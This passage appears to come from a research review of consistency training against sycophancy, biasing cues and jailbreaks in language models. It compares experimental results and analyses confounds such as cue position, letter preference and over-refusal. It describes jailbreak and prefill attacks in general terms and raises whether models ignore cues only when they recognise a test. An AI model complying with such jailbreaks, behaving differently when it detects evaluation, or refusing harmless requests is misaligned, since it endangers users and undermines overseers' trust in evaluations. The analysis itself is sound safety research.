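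RMCT got its result from 64 training questions, whereas BCT needed at least 2,000 to have a significant effect. But RMCT used more compute overall. It sampled 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, for a total of 16,384 responses.

The study's control models behaved much like the untrained models on most held-out biases, so general drift from fine-tuning explains less here than it did for GPT-3.5.

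Chance could still distort the switch rate, because the experiment used one response per prompt. Suppose a model ignores the cue completely but is guessing, and picks the cued option with probability $p$ under either prompt. The chance that it picks another option without the cue and the cued option with it is

$$(1-p)\,p.$$

For $p = 0.2$ this is 16 percent, even though the cue has no effect. But guessing would produce just as many switches away from the cued option, and Imran and colleagues found far fewer of those. Most of the switches toward the cued option must therefore come from the cue.

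The reductions under BCT were smaller than those in GPT-3.5. Imran and colleagues attribute this to the gap between fairly easy training questions and very hard test questions, but they did not test that explanation. If they are right, even a change of questions can weaken the effect if it is large enough. Gupta and colleagues also trained on suggested answers, and found a weaker effect on new types of cue than on the trained one.

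### Jailbreaks that training did not include

Irpan and colleagues tested sycophancy only with new questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer to an MMLU question, Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggestion in 67.8 percent of responses before consistency training, 79.5 percent after BCT, and 80.1 percent after ACT. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0 percent and rose to 89.2 percent after BCT. Its increase to 86.7 percent after ACT was within the margin of error.

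For the jailbreak experiments, they trained each model on harmful requests wrapped in role-play instructions, adversarial prefixes and suffixes, or long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the cases in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the wrapped one, between 830 and 1,330 per model. The tests used different requests and both familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks. On ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, BCT cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. On WildguardTest, a collection of jailbreak attempts labelled by people, the rate fell from 47.2 to 8.4 percent. ACT reduced the rates much less, to 52.2 and 24.0 percent.

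There is no separate figure for the unfamiliar jailbreaks, but the overall rate limits how bad it could be. Let $a$ be the overall success rate and $u$ the share of test prompts with an unfamiliar jailbreak. Then

$$a = (1-u)\,a_{\text{familiar}} + u\,a_{\text{new}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a_{\text{new}} \le \frac{a}{u}.$$

BCT also worked on unfamiliar jailbreaks, unless they were very rare in the ClearHarm test. If half the prompts used them, at most 5.8 percent of those attacks succeeded. If only a tenth did, at most 29 percent succeeded, still less than half the original overall rate.

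A model trained with BCT may resist a new jailbreak without having learned to ignore it. Every training target was a refusal, so the model could also lower its loss by refusing more often in general. A model that truly ignored the wrapping would still help with a harmless request in the same style. After BCT, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 73.1 percent of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in one benchmark, down from 98.1, and 77.9 percent in another, down from 89.5, so part of its resistance was over-refusal. The evidence for real transfer is stronger for Gemma 3 27B. BCT cut its ClearHarm rate from 76.4 to 11.0 percent, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 97.1 to 89.4 percent on the first benchmark and did not change on the second. The two benchmarks have only 105 and 86 harmless prompts, so the exact sizes of these side effects are uncertain.

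In all of these experiments, the model already refused the plain requests used in training, and that starting point seems to matter. Africa and Mani deliberately made 20 models sycophantic, and ACT lowered sycophancy in only 2 of them.

### From one kind of failure to another

Gautam and colleagues asked whether training a model against one kind of failure protects it against others. They trained three versions of Gemma 3 27B, one each against sycophancy, jailbreaks and frustration. Frustration here means responses that resemble distress after a user has repeatedly rejected the model's answers. The sycophancy version was trained with *MLP consistency training* (MLPCT), a relative of ACT that matches activations inside the network's feed-forward layers. The other two were trained with BCT.

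| Training | Sycophancy (BRR ratio) | Jailbreak success | Frustration score | Prefill effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Lower is better in every column. The frustration score is another model's rating from 0 to 10, averaged over the turns of a conversation. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's response, such as "Yes, absolutely". The last column shows how much this increases compliance with harmful requests.

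The 0.42 stands out because training on jailbreaks removed more than half of the sycophancy bias, although the training data contained no sycophancy prompts. Gautam and colleagues suggest that both failures involve a confident but misleading context, and that the model learns to refuse more consistently to go along with it. But jailbreak success in the same model rose slightly, from 0.49 to 0.51. If training did not make the model more resistant to jailbreaks, that resistance cannot have carried over to sycophancy, and something else about the training must have changed the model's answers.

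All three kinds of training reduced the prefill effect to between 0.34 and 0.40, though none of them targeted it. Because the results are so similar, one possible explanation is that fine-tuning itself caused the reduction. A self-training control would show whether it did, but the comparison did not include one.

Training against frustration raised jailbreak success from 0.49 to 0.87. Gautam and colleagues explain that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. On this account, the model carries over a policy for responding. A policy of not going along with the context helps against both jailbreaks and sycophancy, while a policy of continued engagement reduces frustration but makes the model easier to jailbreak. General invariance would not have this drawback, because jailbreaks would no longer affect the model.

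In an online post about the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues write that they "cherry-picked" the strongest intervention for each failure and that the transfer is not yet well understood. Because the table covers one model and three interventions chosen this way, it shows that such transfer can happen, but not how often.

Gautam and colleagues also tested transfer within one kind of failure, in which harmless biographical facts in a prompt can lead a model to adopt the identity of the person they describe. Given 32 such facts, the original model did so in 93 percent of its answers for harmful figures, such as Stalin and Voldemort, and in 97 percent for benign ones. After BCT with facts about Hitler alone, the rate fell to zero for all 44 personas, including the 43 absent from training. Training on Gandhi instead had the same result. They conclude that the model learned to avoid adopting any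 persona from biographical facts, not only Hitler's.

The personas were new, but the four test questions, such as "What is your name?", were among the 19 used in training. A model that had learned to give its usual answers to those particular questions would have scored equally well.

ACT generalized differently from the same training pairs. After ACT, the model never adopted the identity of Hitler, Saddam Hussein or Gaddafi, but it still adopted Attila's every time and Genghis Khan's in 83 percent of answers. Gautam and colleagues interpret this as suppression of ideological content. That would resemble cue discounting, since the effect would fade as the facts became less like Hitler's. However, ACT also fully suppressed the identities of Darwin and Pythagoras, who hardly fit that interpretation, and the result for each person is based on only six answers.

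In the same research, AttCT also clearly failed to transfer within sycophancy. On Gemma 3 4B, it reduced the BRR on MMLU from 0.517 to 0.005, but the trained model still gave sycophantic answers to 76.6 percent of the questions in an older Anthropic benchmark, in which users describe their views and then ask for an opinion. Gautam and colleagues list that benchmark among the tests on which no current method works well. It may be a poor test of invariance, because the user's view could be relevant to the answer. Chua and colleagues left it out of their study after noticing that models' responses were explicitly framed as answers from the user's perspective.

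### Transfer without general invariance

Consistency training can reduce biases left out of training. In GPT-3.5, BCT on one bias reduced seven others by more than self-training did. In Llama, BCT on a different bias also reduced held-out biases on average. General invariance to biasing cues could explain these results, but so could any of several narrower changes.

The narrowest explanation is shared wording. Several held-out cues name an option by its letter, as the trained cue does, so a model that discounts such text would resist them too. This explains the wrong few-shot result and perhaps the distractor fact result, but not why "Are you sure?" lost two thirds of its effect, or why the effect of the black squares, which use no words, fell 13 points more than under the control.

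BCT teaching the model to heed warnings in the prompts can't be the main cause of the transfer. For four of the held-out biases in Chua and colleagues' suite, the prompts include a warning, for example that an added fact may be irrelevant. The average ratio is 0.59 for these four and 0.61 for the four without a warning.

A general habit of ignoring asides fits the results better. A model with this habit would attend to the question and its options and give little weight to anything else in the prompt. It would resist many kinds of added text but gain nothing on the positional bias or on paraphrased questions, which have no added text to ignore. GPT-3.5 showed both patterns. The habit should also do harm where the user's remarks matter. One sign of this is that BCT lowered accuracy from 52.4 to 45.0 percent on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes. The weak result on wrong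 arguments fits less well, since an argument is also added text, unless copying its steps is a separate problem.

The result on "Are you sure?" may have an even simpler explanation. The measure counts only changes away from a correct answer, so a model that had just stopped changing its answers would score very well. To rule that out, an evaluator would also have to check whether the model still corrects its wrong answers.

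Drift from fine-tuning explains part of GPT-3.5's reduction in bias on held-out cues, and this drift can look just like resistance to bias. Gupta and colleagues found that much of one method's apparent advantage on new cues came from a growing preference for the answer D, which makes a model less likely to pick any other letter a cue suggests.

Test recognition is also possible, since the test prompts for new bias types mostly looked like the training prompts. The GPT-3.5 study tested hindsight bias by having the model judge bets, and positional bias by having it compare two texts. The average ratio for these two biases is 0.84, against 0.52 for the six biases tested with ordinary exam questions. This gap would be expected if the effect depended partly on the exam format. But the positional bias also lacks cue text, and two of the six exam biases did about as badly as hindsight or worse,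 so the comparison is weak evidence.

The 0.42 from jailbreak training suggests the opposite. Jailbreak prompts are not multiple-choice questions, so training on them could hardly have taught a model to ignore cues only when it sees lettered options. If the reduction in sycophancy holds up against a self-training control, it will be the best evidence so far that what the model learned doesn't depend on the exam format.

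## Dependence on the position, wording and correctness of the cue

The studies that introduced BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT tested their models only with cues that name a wrong answer, and none of them moved the trained cue to a new place in the prompt to see whether the effect persisted. Gupta and colleagues trained models with all four methods on the same data, and tested them both with cues that name the correct answer and with the trained cue moved. Moving the cue helps separate general invariance from cue discounting, because a hint at the bottom of a prompt is as irrelevant as one at the top but looks less like the hints from training.

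### One training set for four methods

They used two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and asked them to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. The training set had 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. They chose this position so that ACT could compare the whole question. The suggestion happened to be correct in 239 cases.

They tested the models on two sets of new questions:

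- *The test set* has 1,703 items, with the trained cue and five held-out types: a planted earlier answer, a distractor fact, wrong few-shot examples, an argument for one option, and the black squares.
- *The cue battery* has 400 questions. Each appears with six wordings of a suggestion, three from the training family and three new, at four positions: before the question, just before the options, just after the options, and at the very end. The suggestion names the correct answer in some prompts and a wrong one in others.

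*Harmful-cue following* is the rate at which a wrong cue makes a model give the cued letter, among questions it answers correctly without a cue. *Helpful-cue following* is the rate at which a correct cue makes the model answer correctly, among questions it answers wrongly without a cue.

Gupta and colleagues wrote down predictions before each experiment, in a file they only added to, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched their predictions. Nobody outside the team can verify the file's timestamps, and the later predictions drew on earlier results. For example, they first saw the position effect on Gemma, so only the Llama results test it independently. They did not plan most of the detailed comparisons of correct and wrong cues in advance.

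### Weaker transfer to new types of cue

The table gives harmful-cue following on the test set, in percent. The held-out columns average the five new types of cue.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, held-out | Llama, trained cue | Llama, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| Self-training control | 23.7 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 54.5 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
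| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

Every method weakened the influence of the trained cue, but had less effect on cue types held out of training. On Gemma, ACT and AttCT made the model follow the trained cue about half as much, but reduced how much it followed held-out cues by only about a tenth.

Llama's average result on held-out cues shows no apparent benefit from BCT because it combines changes in opposite directions. After BCT, Llama followed a planted earlier answer less often (58.0 percent, down from 75.1) and an argument for a wrong option much more often (74.3 percent, up from 50.9). Gemma also became more susceptible to arguments. For GPT-3.5, too, arguments were among the cues on which BCT worked least well. Cue discounting can explain why arguments keep their influence, since they hardly resemble bare suggestions,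 but not why that influence grew in Llama and Gemma.

BCT looks better when compared with the self-training control. On Llama, the same fine-tuning without a cue raised held-out cue following to 54.5 percent, 12 points above BCT. On Gemma, BCT ended 15 points below the control on held-out cues, a larger difference than the 12 points on the trained cue. By this comparison, BCT's added effect carries over to new cue types, and on Llama it roughly cancels out the increase in cue following caused by the fine-tuning itself. However, the control used the learning rate chosen for BCT, and these held-out differences have no confidence intervals.

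### A preference for the letter D

RMCT has the lowest rates in the table, but part of its lead on Gemma is an artifact. After RMCT, Gemma answered D on 54 percent of the questions without a cue. No model trained with any of the other three methods gave one letter on more than about a third of those questions.

A model that always answers D gets a perfect score on harmful-cue following, even though it has learned nothing about cues. The metric counts only questions the model gets right, which here are those whose answer is D. A wrong cue on these questions names A, B or C, but the model still answers D, so its harmful-cue following is zero. RMCT did make Gemma give one constant answer at the higher learning rates, and Gupta and colleagues excluded those models.

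For the remaining models, they built a comparison model by adding a constant to each letter's score in the original model:

$$s'(a \mid x) = s_0(a \mid x) + c_a.$$

The constants $c_a$ were chosen so that the comparison model gave each letter about as often as the trained model did on questions without a cue. The comparison model has the same letter preference but no consistency training, so the trained model counts as resisting cues only if it follows them less often than the comparison model does.

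On held-out cues, Gemma's rate was 19 points below its comparison model's after RMCT and 16 points below after BCT. Correcting for the comparison model therefore cuts RMCT's lead over BCT from 14 points to about 3. On the trained cue, BCT had the larger drop, at 32 points compared with 24 for RMCT. On Llama, RMCT still has a clear lead on held-out cues after the correction, with a drop of 19 points compared with 7 for ACT, 5 for AttCT and almost nothing for BCT.

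A different measurement error briefly made BCT look harmful. The first version of the analysis took each answer from the first output token and did not account for Llama often starting with an opening bracket attached to the letter. The result differed from the written answer on 19.7 percent of the BCT model's prompts and made held-out cue following appear to rise. Scoring the written answers removed this apparent rise.

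### Correct cues lose as much influence as wrong ones

To compare correct and wrong cues fairly, Gupta and colleagues used questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong without a cue. They placed the cue before the options and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models gave the suggested letter before and after training.

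| Method | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 |
| ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 |
| AttCT | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 |
| RMCT | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 |

The starting values differ slightly because each trained model gets a different set of questions wrong. In every row, the two cues lose about the same amount of influence.

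Gupta and colleagues call a change *selective* if it lowers harmful-cue following by at least 5 points and helpful-cue following by at most half as much. Over all four positions, helpful-cue following fell 1.10 to 1.36 times as much as harmful-cue following, except in Llama after BCT, where the ratio was 3.55 because harmful-cue following hardly fell.

This is unsurprising because a model minimizes each training objective by ignoring the cue, whether or not it is correct. Even on the 239 training questions with a correct suggestion, BCT's target differed from the suggestion 144 times for Gemma and 114 times for Llama.

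The result also isn't evidence against general invariance, which predicts the same outcome for bare hints. Even the untrained models followed correct and wrong hints at similar rates, 58 to 66 percent for correct hints and 56 to 59 percent for wrong ones. But the result does show a drawback that tests with only wrong cues cannot reveal. If users are usually right about the questions a model gets wrong, a model that ignores their hints will make more mistakes.

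The drawback would be more serious if models also stopped responding to reasons. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), by Ma, Zou and colleagues, tests this with two-turn conversations in which the user either pushes back without evidence or offers some. Methods that made models yield less to unsupported pressure often also made them less likely to revise an answer when given evidence, even when the training optimized for both resisting pressure and responding to evidence. These were general methods against sycophancy, so the result suggests a risk for consistency training but does not measure it.

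### The effect of moving the cue

The next table shows the percentage of harmful-cue following that each method removed at each position in the cue battery. A negative number means the model followed wrong cues more often after training than before.

| Model and method | Before the question (trained) | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95 | 89 | 40 | 18 |
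| Gemma, ACT | 92 | 79 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91 | 78 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92 | 92 | 54 | 38 |
| Llama, BCT | 72 | 46 | −15 | −21 |
| Llama, ACT | 93 | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92 | 67 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97 | 92 | 75 | 62 |

ACT and AttCT removed over 90 percent of harmful-cue following on both models when the cue was at the trained position, but less than 10 percent when it was at the end of the prompt. An evaluator who tested only the trained position would have concluded that the bias was nearly gone.

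RMCT seems to hold up better, but on Gemma the preference for D again distorts the figures. The three RMCT runs on Gemma answered D on 62, 53 and 42 percent of clean questions in the battery, and their measured reductions with the cue just after the options followed the same order, at 65, 54 and 43 percent. Gupta and colleagues therefore used a stricter count, which treats every wrong answer to a cued prompt as following the cue and leaves out questions whose correct answer is the letter the model picks most often. On this count, RMCT on Gemma removed only 18 percent with the cue just after the options and 10 percent with it at the end, less than BCT at both positions. RMCT held up better only on Llama, where it still removed 63 and 51 percent.

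Cues placed after the answer options had a stronger effect even before consistency training. Gemma initially followed 88 percent of wrong cues at the end of the prompt, compared with 49 percent at the front. To test whether this difference explained why training worked less well on late cues, Gupta and colleagues compared only cues that the original model had followed at similar rates in both positions. For these cues, ACT still reduced how often Llama followed harmful cues by 82 percent when they came before the options, but by only 17 percent when they came after.

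Wording mattered far less than position. When the cue came before the options, most of the trained models resisted the three new wordings about as well as those from the training family. At the trained position, for example, BCT removed 95 percent of Gemma's harmful-cue following for both sets of wordings. For Llama, it removed 77 percent with the new wordings and 66 percent with the familiar ones. The training data contained 51 templates, so the new wordings may have been similar to ones the models had already seen.

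Position may matter so much because these language models process a prompt from left to right. A cue at the front can change how a model processes the question and every option, whereas a cue at the end can affect only the few tokens after it. Training with early cues may protect the processing of the question but barely change the path from a late cue to the answer. This fits the finding that ACT and AttCT mostly change layers before the attention heads that carry cues to the answer.

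### Attempts to repair BCT

Position dependence was easier to repair than the lack of selectivity. When Gupta and colleagues varied the cue's position, as Chua and colleagues had in their original recipe, BCT reduced how often models followed harmful cues at the end of the prompt by 93 percent on Gemma and 55 percent on Llama. But on Llama the reduction for cues at the front fell from 72 to 38 percent, and Gemma's accuracy without a cue fell to 36.9 percent, from 45.4 percent before any training. Correct cues still lost more influence than wrong ones.

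A variant called *response-only BCT* worked better on Gemma. The main BCT runs, like those on GPT-3.5, also trained the model to predict the prompt, so most of the training signal came from the questions. Response-only BCT trains on the answer alone. It also dropped the general instruction data and used a learning rate ten times higher, so it is unclear which of the three changes helped. Held-out cue following fell from 54.6 to 19.3 percent, the best result of any method on Gemma. Every training cue was at the front of the prompt, but the method removed 85 percent of harmful-cue following when the cue was at the end, compared with 98 percent when it was at the front, so training with cues in one position does not have to produce an effect tied to that position.

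To make BCT selective, they tried targets that take account of whether the cue might be right. *Bayes-BCT* treats the user as a source who is correct with probability $r$. For a question with $K$ options, it samples each target from

$$p(a) \propto p_0(a \mid x)\, L(a), \qquad L(a) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } a \text{ is the cued option,} \\ \dfrac{1-r}{K-1} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's distribution on the clean prompt. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.2, and C and D 0.1 each, and the user suggests B. With $r = 0.8$, B's weight is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ and the other three together have $0.8 \times 0.2/3 \approx 0.053$. The target is therefore B with probability 0.75. With $r = 0.5$ it is B with probability 0.43.

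*Gold-gated BCT* uses the correct answers instead. It keeps a target that is correct, replaces a wrong target with the correct answer if the cue points to that answer, and drops the question if both the target and the cue are wrong.

Neither method became selective. The table shows the drops on Gemma, in percentage points, over all positions. A selective change would have a ratio of at most 0.5.

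| Variant | Drop in harmful-cue following | Drop in helpful-cue following | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 30 | 38 | 1.26 |
| Bayes-BCT, r = 0.5 | 23 | 31 | 1.32 |
| Bayes-BCT, r = 0.8 | 19 | 28 | 1.45 |
| Gold-gated BCT | 23 | 24 | 1.06 |
| Response-only BCT | 57 | 65 | 1.15 |

The likely reason for the Bayes-BCT result is that only a fifth of the training cues were correct, so targets that trust the user 80 percent of the time teach the model to follow many wrong suggestions. The failure of gold-gated BCT may reflect a more basic limit, since a bare suggestion looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A model can tell the difference only from what it knows about the subject, but helpful-cue following counts only the questions that the model got wrong.

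### Training with cues that are right half the time

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, changed the incentive instead of the target text. Their method, Epistemic Independence Training, uses reinforcement learning on questions with two options and a claim such as "90% of people choose" one of them. The claim is right exactly half the time, so it carries no information about the answer. Unlike consistency training, the method needs the correct answers, because the reward depends on them:

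| | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The claim favours the wrong option | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| The claim favours the correct option | 1.0 | −0.3 |

The model also gets a small bonus for showing its reasoning in the right format. It earns more for a correct answer when the claim is wrong, which is meant to stop it from learning to agree with the crowd.

Wang and colleagues argue that the best policy under this reward is to ignore the claim, but the numbers don't quite balance. Let $q$ be the probability, judged from the question alone, that the option favoured by the claim is correct. Choosing that option earns $q - 0.5(1-q)$ on average, and choosing the other earns $1.5(1-q) - 0.3q$. The two are equal when

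$$1.5q - 0.5 = 1.5 - 1.8q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{2}{3.3} \approx 0.61.$$

A model that maximizes the reward should therefore pick the crowd's option only if it is at least 61 percent sure that the option is correct, and otherwise go against the crowd.

There was no sign of overcorrection on the trained cue. When the prompt contained a wrong claim, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 83.3 percent of the test questions correctly after training, up from 70.1 percent before. When the claim was correct, its accuracy rose from 83.8 to 91.9 percent.

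The method kept accuracy high when the crowd was right, but it did not reliably teach the models to follow only correct claims. After training, the larger model scored 84.4 percent without any claim. It seemed to use claims selectively, since a correct one raised its accuracy by 7.5 points and a wrong one lowered it by only 1.1. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B showed the opposite pattern after training, gaining 0.1 points from a correct claim and losing 6.7 from a wrong one.

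It mattered that the claim favoured each option equally often. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only with wrong claims, it kept its answer under a wrong claim 84.2 percent of the time, up from 63.6 percent, but under a correct claim that rate fell from 90.4 to 71.2 percent because the model had learned to oppose the claim. Balance alone was not enough. With balanced claims but no rewards and penalties tied to them, the model kept its answer under a wrong claim only 65.8 percent of the time, barely more than before training.

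They also tested three biases that were absent from training. The figures are the share of answers that stayed the same when the bias was added, on Qwen3-4B:

- Irrelevant personal details, placed after the options like the trained cue: from 40.6 to 79.7 percent.
- An appeal to authority, attached to the text of a wrong option: from 68.5 to 72.9 percent.
- A swapped order of options, with the correct answer in second place: from 38.6 to 36.4 percent.

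The largest transfer is to the cue in the trained position, which would fit the position effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that placement could have influenced the comparison. But the 39-point gain is doubtful, because the untrained model's figures for personal details differ by no more than a tenth of a point between the validation and test questions, which cover different subjects. One set of figures may have been copied from the other by mistake. On two other benchmarks, the gains for personal details were 0.3 and 4.3 points. The failure on option order matches BCT's result on GPT-3.5.

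### Does BCT memorize surface forms?

Han and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about BCT. They claim that models trained on fixed target texts tend to "merely memorize the surface forms of the training distribution", and that OPCT generalizes better because the model trains on its own responses. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model picked the wrong answer the user suggested, with the BRR, also in percent, in brackets.

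| Model | No training | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 (10.3) | 12.9 (6.6) | 8.6 (2.5) |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8 (13.3) | 12.0 (6.6) | 8.9 (3.5) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 (5.6) | 8.7 (3.3) | 6.7 (1.2) |
| Average | 15.4 (9.7) | 11.2 (5.5) | 8.1 (2.4) |

The gap between 11.2 and 8.1 percent understates the difference because both rates include ordinary mistakes. Measured by the BRR, BCT removed 43 percent of the bias on average and OPCT removed 75 percent.

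This is good evidence that OPCT worked better, but not that BCT memorized anything. A memorizing model would do well on the training wordings and badly on new ones, so testing the claim requires results on both. Han and colleagues report results only on new prompts. If BCT also removed just 43 percent of the bias on familiar wordings, it would only be the weaker method. BCT also had less training, with one stored response per question, while OPCT sampled four new ones per prompt. Training the three models took about 48 hours with OPCT and 2.5 hours with BCT.

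The test was also close to the training data, since both used MMLU questions and the same kinds of suggestions, such as opinions, hedged guesses and appeals to experts. The cue battery, however, compares familiar wordings with new ones, and BCT handled the new ones about as well or better. This is evidence that the model doesn't rely on memorized wording, at least when the training data contain many templates.

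The other support for the claim comes from jailbreaks. Han and colleagues trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, and let it revise its prompts over several rounds for each of 83 new harmful requests. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the outcome. According to the abstract, BCT held off 87 percent of the attacks, but according to the introduction the attacker broke 87 percent. The text of the results section puts the average success rate against BCT at 5 percent. The detailed results table is the most reliable, since its percentages match whole numbers of requests:

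| Model | No training | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% broken | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% broken | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% broken | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On average, the attacker broke about 10 percent of the requests against BCT, not 87 percent. The zero for gpt-oss-20b is weak evidence of robustness, because BCT had damaged that model so badly that its score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 90.6 to 6.8 percent. On the two Qwen models, OPCT was clearly more robust, but BCT also stopped more than four fifths of the requests, even though the attacker had written the prompts specifically to defeat it. A model that had only memorized its training jailbreaks should have done much worse. However, the attacker started from examples in the same role-play style, so the new attacks may have resembled the training jailbreaks.

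### Cue discounting without test recognition

The position effect is the clearest evidence so far for cue discounting. Under general invariance, a suggestion should lose its influence wherever it appears. With ACT and AttCT, suggestions lost nearly all their influence at the front of the prompt but kept nearly all of it at the end. In the formula for the three rules, $\lambda$ is small for early cues and close to 1 for late ones. The discount carried over to new wordings, so it depended more on the cue's position and type than on its exact wording.

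The same evidence counts against the simplest form of test recognition, in which a model ignores cues whenever it detects an exam. Every prompt in the cue battery looks like an exam question, with lettered options and an instruction to pick one, so such a model would have ignored cues at all four positions. The models could have learned to recognize something narrower, such as a prompt that opens with a guess before any question. But on these prompts that rule would give the same answers as discounting early suggestions, so the results can be explained without assuming that the models represent anything about tests.

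The argument is weaker for Llama after RMCT and Gemma after response-only BCT. Both models resisted suggestions fairly well at every position, which could mean either that they had become generally invariant to suggestions or that they had learned to ignore them only in exams. The cue battery contains only exam-like prompts, so its results can't show which explanation is correct.

It is unclear how far the position effect extends. Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are far smaller than current commercial models, using only small LoRA additions and direct letter answers. BCT and RMCT were designed for answers with written-out reasoning, which might give a model more chance to notice and reject a late hint. When Gupta and colleagues ran RMCT in its original setting, with reasoning, it reduced switching toward the trained cue from 65 to 36 percent, while the original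 team's logs show a fall to about 14 percent. This replication may therefore understate what RMCT can do.

There is some evidence that larger models also follow correct cues less often after training. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Tang and Khanna, who trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on a target equivalent to BCT's and found that the models agreed less often with users who suggested the correct answer. There is no comparable test of cue position in models of that size.

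## Whether the source of the bias is removed or only masked

After ACT and AttCT, a suggestion at the end of the prompt still influenced models almost as much as before. The mechanism for following cues was therefore probably still in place, and training had only kept early cues from triggering it. Answers alone can't show whether this is true, so several teams have examined the trained models' internals.

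*Removal* means that the internal process that carries a cue to the answer is gone or no longer responds to cues. *Masking* means that the process remains, but something before or after it weakens its effect. As a simplification, the fraction $\lambda$ of a cue's push that survives training can be split into three factors:

$$\lambda = u \cdot g \cdot d.$$

Here $u$ is the share of the cue's signal that still reaches the process, $g$ is how strongly the process responds compared with before training, and $d$ is the share of the process's output that still moves the answer. All three are 1 before training. Removal makes $g$ zero, while masking leaves $g$ near 1 and makes $u$ or $d$ small.

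Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 for a hint at the top of an exam question. If that is because $g$ is 0.1, the hint should have a weak effect wherever it appears, unless it can influence the answer by another route. But if $u$ is 0.1 because training changed how the model handles early hints, a hint placed elsewhere may reach the process at full strength, returning $\lambda$ to 1.

If training removes the process, test recognition also can't explain the drop in any bias that depends entirely on that process, because it no longer exists to produce the bias outside tests. Masking the process is compatible with general invariance, cue discounting and test recognition.

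### Finding the heads that carry a cue

The main tool for this question is *activation patching*, which replaces part of a model's internal computation and checks whether the answer changes. For attention heads it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, which it answers correctly, and record what the chosen heads output at the last token, where the answer begins.
2. Run the same model on the cued prompt and confirm that it now gives the cued wrong answer.
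3. Run the cued prompt again, but overwrite the outputs of the chosen heads with the recorded ones.
4. Check whether the correct answer returns.

If overwriting certain attention heads changes the model's answer, the cue's effect on that question depended on those heads. Researchers repeat the test with randomly chosen heads, since overwriting any heads might change the answer.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, a companion to their comparison of the four methods, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) applied patching to models without consistency training. They tested four types of cue: a suggested answer, a planted earlier answer, a distractor fact and a wrong few-shot example. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching eight heads reversed 69 to 92 percent of the errors that these cues caused, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8 percent. Patching also worked on types of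 cue that the researchers had not used to choose the heads, reversing 60 to 98 percent of the resulting errors in the two models they tested this way. In Qwen-2.5-14B, however, the effect was spread over more heads.

They call these heads a circuit and divide them into *readers*, which mostly attend to the letter of the cued option, and *writers*, which carry much of the cue's effect on the answer. The evidence doesn't fully support the tidy mechanism these names imply. The researchers tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2B, and in that model the writers also passed on the effect of three random heads from the same layers.

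A shared route would explain why training on one cue weakens others. If a user's guess and a planted answer both act through the same few heads, a change that weakens the signal into or out of those heads can affect both. A shared route might even explain the large drop in the "Are you sure?" bias on GPT-3.5. In a similar test, where a user challenges a correct answer, patching the heads reversed 75 percent of the retractions in Gemma-2-2B and 44 percent in Llama. The Llama result fell short of the 50 percent pass mark the researchers had set. Outsiders can't run the same test on GPT-3.5 because its weights are not public.

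The shared route may also explain why transfer fails in some cases. The positional bias and rephrased questions add no text, so they may not use the heads.

The explanation is much weaker outside multiple choice. Gupta and colleagues found that the circuit plays only a modest role in sycophancy in free-form answers. A simple account based on attention doesn't fit jailbreaks either. Gautam and colleagues found that harmful jailbreak text drew attention away from the request by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Switching off selected heads reduced compliance, but nobody has shown that these are the heads that carry hints in exam questions.

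### The same heads after consistency training

If consistency training had removed the circuit, the remaining errors would have a different cause, and patching the circuit would no longer correct them. Gupta and colleagues tested this on the models they had trained with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT. They patched the heads they had chosen before training, seven in Gemma-2-2B and three in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the percentage of cue-induced errors that patching corrected.

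| Training | Gemma, circuit | Gemma, best random set | Llama, circuit | Llama, best random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 7 | 65 | 7 |
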